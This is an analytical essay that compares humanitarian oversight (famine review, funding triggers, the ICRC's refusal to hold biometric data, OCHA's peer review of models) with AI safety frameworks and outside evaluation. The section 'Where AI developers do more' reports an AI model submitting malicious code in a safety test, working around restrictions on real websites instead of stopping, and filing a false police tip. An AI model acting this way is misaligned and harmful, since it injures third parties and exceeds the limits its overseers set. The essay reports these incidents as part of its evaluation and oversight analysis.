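Auditors and courts usually examine a decision after it has harmed someone. Aid agencies also have safeguards meant to prevent harm, including a committee that checks famine findings, peer review of forecasting models and limits on the data staff may collect. Some of these look stricter than the rules AI companies follow, and general AI safety practice may seem to lack comparable oversight.

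Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety frameworks in which they promise stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. They also publish system cards, which are long reports on what a new model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a framework for managing AI risks, and outside groups such as the non-profit METR test models or examine a company's evidence.

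| Humanitarian safeguard | What it can stop | Nearest counterpart in AI | What the counterpart can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Review Committee | A famine classification | Outside evaluation, such as METR's | Nothing, unless the company acts on it |
| Thresholds for anticipatory action | Delay in releasing money | Thresholds in safety frameworks | A release without extra safeguards, if the company judges that the model has reached the threshold |
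| ICRC biometrics policy | A biometric database for aid distribution | Data protection law and company privacy rules | Unlawful collection, where a regulator has power |
| OCHA's peer review of models | Nothing, because it is advisory | System cards | Nothing, because they only inform |
| Inter-agency guidance on data | Nothing directly | NIST framework | Nothing, because it is voluntary |

### Famine findings need an outside review

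Under IPC rules, analysts cannot classify a current or projected famine until the Famine Review Committee has examined the case. According to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), four to six independent experts lead the committee, and a review usually takes two to three weeks. A preparatory team first identifies the main problems in the country group's analysis. The committee then assesses the amount and reliability of the direct evidence on diet, malnutrition and deaths, and publishes its report on the IPC website.

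A government can't prevent a review just by dominating the country group. A review can also begin if the group fails to agree, if the IPC's global support unit is worried about an area, or if a partner organisation formally asks for one (IPC, 2024). In 2020 the committee concluded that famine was likely in four areas of Pibor county, South Sudan, after the national group had failed to agree. A team that included Sharp then reviewed the IPC process there in *Independent Review of the IPC South Sudan* (2021).

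In June 2024 the committee declined to endorse a FEWS NET analysis that famine had probably begun in northern Gaza, because the evidence was too uncertain. The next month it confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. These decisions are strong evidence that the committee's review affects which findings are labeled famine, although it can't make anyone deliver food.

At the famine threshold, 20 people a day would die in Dorrin, so 280 to 420 would die during a review of two to three weeks. Agencies can send food without the famine label, but a donor that insists on the label would have to wait for the review to end.

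The rule also guards better against false alarms than against missed famines. Analysts need a review to place a district in Phase 5 but not to leave it in Phase 4. The support unit or a partner can challenge a Phase 4 classification, but only if they suspect a problem. Um Baru and Kernoi were not even on the IPC's list of places at risk.

A small committee can examine possible famines closely because there are few of them. In the 15 years to October 2024, the IPC counted four confirmed famines and projected famine in three other cases. The same experts could not check thousands of monthly forecasts from a model. NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* also calls for naming the committee's members and making their expertise clear, so that there is a record of who made each decision.

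AI developers have begun to allow independent review of a single grave question, similar to that in humanitarian oversight. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. It estimated that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

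METR needed Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. An IPC partner, by contrast, can ask for a famine review without the permission of the government concerned. Regulators are gaining some comparable power over AI companies, since the EU's AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. But no general rule requires an outside committee to agree before a company announces that a model is safe to release.

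### Thresholds that release money

Anticipatory funds set money aside and release it when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. OCHA reports that up to $140 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund backs its schemes.

In the Philippines, for example, the fund pays out if a forecast gives a more than 50% chance that a typhoon will damage 80,000 houses in a specified area, according to OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data. People may still choose the recipients. *Seeing is Predicting* (Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau, 2022) describes a Philippine scheme in which a machine-learning model predicts damage for each municipality and local committees then select the households.

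Crossing these thresholds has triggered aid. On 8 September 2025 the River Benue passed the flood threshold in Adamawa, a Nigerian state affected by the Boko Haram insurgency. This released $7 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action in West and Central Africa*. In 2026 drought forecasts for Mauritania crossed pre-set thresholds, and agencies began early aid intended to protect 120,000 people, according to Middle East Online's *Mauritania bets on early intervention to shield 120,000 people from drought*.

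A payment alone doesn't show that early aid worked better than later aid would have. Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that Burkina Faso's flood plan, which the government activated in 2025, includes a way to assess whether it did.

The choice of threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that early action costs $10 million and prevents $30 million in losses if a drought comes. If the money is wasted when no drought comes, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of drought exceeds 33%. But some activities, such as repairing wells, are useful in any year. If they are worth $4 million without a drought, the break-even probability p satisfies

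30p + 4(1 − p) = 10

This gives p = 23%, so the fund can act on a weaker warning. Reviewers of a drought trigger in Niger reasoned similarly. They considered a false alarm more tolerable than a missed drought because the planned activities would help people either way (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, *Model Report*, 2023).

Using forecasts to trigger funding has worked mainly for weather and disease. When OCHA's leaders asked whether conflict forecasts could also be used this way, its data centre reviewed the research and advised in 2022 against relying on those forecasts alone. The models were poor at predicting new conflicts, relied heavily on existing ones, and did not show what help people would need. For example, a forecast of 25 deaths in a month is of little use for estimating how many people will go hungry.

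That advice is a good example of restraint, because the staff who build OCHA's triggers told their own leaders that the evidence was not good enough. The advice did not bind other agencies. Iazzolino and colleagues describe a project in Uganda that modelled the risk of election violence to send medical supplies to dangerous areas in advance.

Thresholds in AI safety frameworks work on the same principle and have also affected decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. But a developer usually judges for itself whether its model has reached a threshold, while officials from several organisations can read the same river gauge.

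The difference matters most when a threshold depends on judgement. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

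War can also make a humanitarian threshold that looks objective depend on judgement. A warring party can withhold data on food prices more easily than it can hide a flood. The Red Cross plan for Somalia relies partly on FEWS NET's projections, which analysts make from incomplete evidence.

### Data the ICRC refuses to hold

The ICRC's biometrics policy better supports the claim that humanitarians do something unusual. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who both worked on the organisation's data protection, describe the policy's background in *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy*. In early 2018 many ICRC staff wanted to use more biometrics, and donors increasingly wanted to track aid money all the way to the recipient. The UN Security Council had recently told governments to collect biometric data to identify terrorists, and some states had pressed aid organisations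 to hand over theirs.

Over 18 months the ICRC reviewed every way it used or might use biometrics. It accepted DNA tests and face matching to find missing people, because they could achieve things other methods could not. It decided against a biometric database for aid distribution because agencies had long handed out food without one, and the main expected benefit, efficiency, did not outweigh the risk to recipients.

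Under the ICRC's biometrics policy (ICRC, 2019), recipients can carry a card that holds their biometric data, but the ICRC keeps no copy. Staff cannot make biometrics a condition of receiving a service. Before a new project, they must assess whether the ICRC and its partners could resist demands for the data from authorities. They should not collect data that could cause harm they cannot prevent. The ICRC's Data Protection Office must also approve any new database.

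This rule was more than a statement of values, because it limited what the ICRC could do. Swissinfo points out that without a database, the ICRC can't use biometrics to check whether someone has registered twice. The ICRC accepted that limitation and worked with cryptographers on Janus, which is meant to allow the check without creating a readable database.

But the policy covers only biometric data, and it did not stop the 2021–22 intrusion, which exposed records that included details of missing people and detainees. A separate Red Cross code covers data used to reunite families. This code did not prevent the breach either, but the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024) credits it in a progress report with guiding the response.

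Oxfam stopped introducing biometrics into its programmes in 2015 and later commissioned the research group The Engine Room (2018) to study the risks and benefits. The researchers found that the risks of holding such data outweighed the benefits in almost all cases. In May 2021, Oxfam approved a policy that allows biometrics within certain "red lines" (Biometric Update, *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*). According to Biometric Update's *You cannot trust a vendor*, Oxfam aims to build in safeguards when staff write a funding proposal, or else not to use biometrics at all.

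A project is much easier to change before a donor has paid for scanners, but WFP's country offices often completed privacy assessments only after they had started using SCOPE.

Technology companies have also refused to hold biometric data. Since 2013, Apple has stored fingerprint templates on customers' phones rather than its own servers, much as the ICRC leaves them on recipients' cards. In 2021, Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. These are mostly privacy decisions rather than part of AI safety frameworks, but they show that the practice did not originate with humanitarian organizations.

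The ICRC has a more distinctive reason for refusing. Its staff have to consider whether the authorities where they work could force them to hand over information about the people they are helping. AI developers also treat governments as possible adversaries, but their safety frameworks focus largely on preventing thieves, including foreign states, from stealing a model. Any AI system that holds personal data in a war should be assessed for the risk of forced disclosure, which standard safety tests of a model's abilities don't measure.

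The evidence that humanitarians treat donors as possible adversaries is weaker. The ICRC resisted pressure to identify every recipient, but its policy requires staff to assess demands from authorities, not the influence of funders. FEWS NET withdrew its Gaza famine alert when its funder asked it to. Not all agencies share the ICRC's caution about governments, either. UNHCR, for example, registered Rohingya refugees jointly with Bangladesh.

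### Peer review without a veto

OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data set up a peer review for predictive models because the sector had no common standard for judging their technical quality. *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) sets out the draft process. An organisation volunteers its model, and unpaid reviewers from elsewhere assess the model's methods, its ethics and whether anyone could act on its output. The reviewers report privately, and the organisation decides whether to publish the results.

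The ethics reviewer fills in a grid with a row for each group, such as residents, donors and the host government, and a column for each possible problem, such as missed crises, false alarms and gaming. In Dorrin, a missed famine would be rated "bad" for residents, while a false alarm might be rated only "worrisome" for a donor. To fill in the grid, reviewers have to consider whom each kind of error harms, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

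Much of this oversight comes from general AI practice. The centre adapted the grid from the work of Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist known for her criticism of algorithms. Organisations also submit a model card, a format Google researchers proposed in 2019 for briefly describing a model's purpose, data and limits.

A review of a drought trigger in Burkina Faso shows how much the process can find. OCHA's *Model Report* (2022) lists these problems, among others:

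- The plan had no way for a person to stop a payment, although an evaluation of a similar scheme in Ethiopia had recommended one.
- It left out the Est region, which was at high risk, without a clear explanation.
- It had no full analysis of risks and benefits and said little about involving local people.
- It did not make clear how far the designers had considered the country's armed conflict.

The technical review still judged the model "ready to be piloted". This may have been reasonable for a small trial, but the ethics reviewer completed the assessment for the 2021 framework only in November 2022. OCHA also both built the model and ran the review, though the reviewers came from other organisations. The report recommended investigating a stop mechanism but did not make one a condition of using the model.

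A stop button would also need limits. It could prevent money from going to an area that an armed group had just seized, but it could also restore the delay that thresholds are meant to remove. One solution would be to let an official stop a payment only for reasons agreed in advance, and to publish each decision.

UNHCR staff assessed the methods of Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, as part of a review. The review led the developers to refine the model and look for specific decision-makers who might use it, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*. The centre postponed the ethics review because nobody had yet decided what actions the forecasts would inform.

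*Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations* (Kbah and Gralla, 2023) found that such evaluations helped build trust in Foresight. It also reports that ethical concerns kept some data, such as social media posts, out of the model. But its evidence came mainly from documents published by the organisations involved, so it can't show whether the review led to better decisions about aid.

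The Centre for Humanitarian Data has since published more reviews, including one in 2024 of a conflict forecasting system built by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED (*Model Report*, 2024). *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics* (Poirier) describes the process as "advisory support". An organisation with a weak model therefore need not submit it, so the published reviews are not a random sample of humanitarian models.

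Compared with a system card, OCHA's review has the advantage of outside reviewers and a specific use to examine. A system card can't cover every decision that customers might make with a general-purpose model. But system cards usually report far more tests of how a model behaves, and leading developers publish them routinely with major releases.

### Principles and guidance

The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024) explains that staff should avoid AI if there are no effective safeguards or if it would weaken the organisation's direct contact with people. If staff cannot explain when, why and how they use a system, they should probably not use it. A Digital Governance Board oversees compliance.

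Devidal, an ICRC policy adviser, calls the document "aspirational" and gives no example of it stopping a system. When staff began mapping the organisation's use of AI, they found that AI was already embedded in areas such as logistics. NIST's framework contains a similar principle, that organisations should stop developing or using AI when its risks are unacceptable, but neither document shows how often anyone has done so.

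Devidal warns that the choice of an AI supplier can affect how warring parties see an aid agency, and therefore its access and its staff's safety. This concern gets less attention in general AI safety guidance. The dispute over WFP and Palantir illustrates how a supplier's military work can make people suspicious even if its software for the agency is secure.

The ICRC also helped write a handbook on data protection in humanitarian action. The handbook lists several possible grounds for using personal data, because consent is often unreliable in an emergency. An agency can instead register someone on the basis of that person's vital interests, but it must still limit the data it collects.

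A committee of UN agencies and other aid organisations has issued guidance on data responsibility for the whole sector. It encourages agencies in each country to agree how sensitive different data are and how to share them. This is useful in war because a list of clinics may be harmless in one province and dangerous in another. But the guidance depends on each agency to carry it out, much as NIST's framework does.

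*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature Food*, recommends using AI selectively, with expert oversight, strong governance and transparent practices. Its authors include FEWS NET staff, who have an interest in arguing that AI can't replace them, but model builders also support the advice, which makes it more persuasive.

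Experts also make errors. IPC committees appear to undercount people in Phase 3 or worse, so an analyst who corrects a model towards the official figure could make it less accurate. A better test would be to record the model's forecast and the expert's revision, then check which was closer to the later survey result.

Formal AI policies seem to lag behind AI use in most of the sector. In a 2025 survey of about 2,500 aid workers by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, around 70% said they used AI at least weekly, but fewer than a quarter said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The respondents chose to take part, so the true shares may differ. Much of the reported use also involves general tools such as chatbots rather than models that select people for aid.

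### Answering to the people affected

Humanitarians have an explicit duty to answer to the people they serve, including those who receive no aid. The Core Humanitarian Standard, which many aid groups have adopted, includes a commitment to let people complain safely and get a response. Some groups pay independent auditors to check whether they follow it. AI safety frameworks contain no equally general duty to people who are affected by a model but don't use it.

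Devidal acknowledges that aid organisations already fall short on accountability to affected people and warns that AI could make this worse. Participants at the Oxford workshop that Iazzolino and colleagues describe also asked who is responsible for making sure predictive systems are ethical.

The word "accountability" can also obscure whether an organization answers to its partners or to the people affected. Button explains that FEWS NET can show partners how it reached its analysis and what remains uncertain. That helps a donor decide whether to trust a warning, but it gives a family no way to challenge a decision that left them out.

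AI companies make fewer promises to the public than humanitarian agencies do, but they face more outside pressure. People can sue them, and the US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony. A family in Dorrin has a stronger stated right to an answer from a UN agency than from an AI developer, but no court can make the agency provide it.

### Where AI developers do more

AI developers and outside evaluators often deliberately try to make a model fail. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person.

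The ICRC has a test centre in Luxembourg where staff try out AI tools before using them, according to *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration* (Root, 2023). But the OCHA reviews for Burkina Faso and Niger do not report any test like the institute's. The Niger reviewers warned that gaps in climate data could make funding unfair between regions, but they did not describe testing how the model behaves when data are missing.

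An equivalent test for a hunger model would require few resources. Testers could take the data from a month when a town was in crisis, delete the price reports, set the number of recorded attacks to zero and check whether the model still predicted a crisis. For a household formula, they could invent families and check how easily a small lie changes the result. They could also present a family whose shop had burnt down and see whether anyone at the registration desk could correct the family's score.

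Some developers also publish accounts of what went wrong. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. As a result, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Such reports can still be late or incomplete. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

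The ICRC's account of its breach meets a similar standard because it covers how the intruders got in and how long they stayed. WFP has disclosed much less about the Gaza breach. Both cases involve stolen data rather than selection errors. A comparable report on a selection error might state, for example, that a formula wrongly rejected 300 families in March, that staff noticed in May, and that 210 of the families had since received food. WFP's public audits describe weak controls and backlogs of complaints, but they do not trace individual errors.

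Outside evaluation is stronger for famine projections than for household selection. FEWS NET and the IPC publish their classifications, so researchers could compare projections with later assessments without asking permission. The IPC also commissioned a study that found an undercount. But an outsider checking a household formula needs a survey of rejected families and the agency's records, which the agency can withhold. METR likewise needed access to Anthropic's internal data for its assessment.
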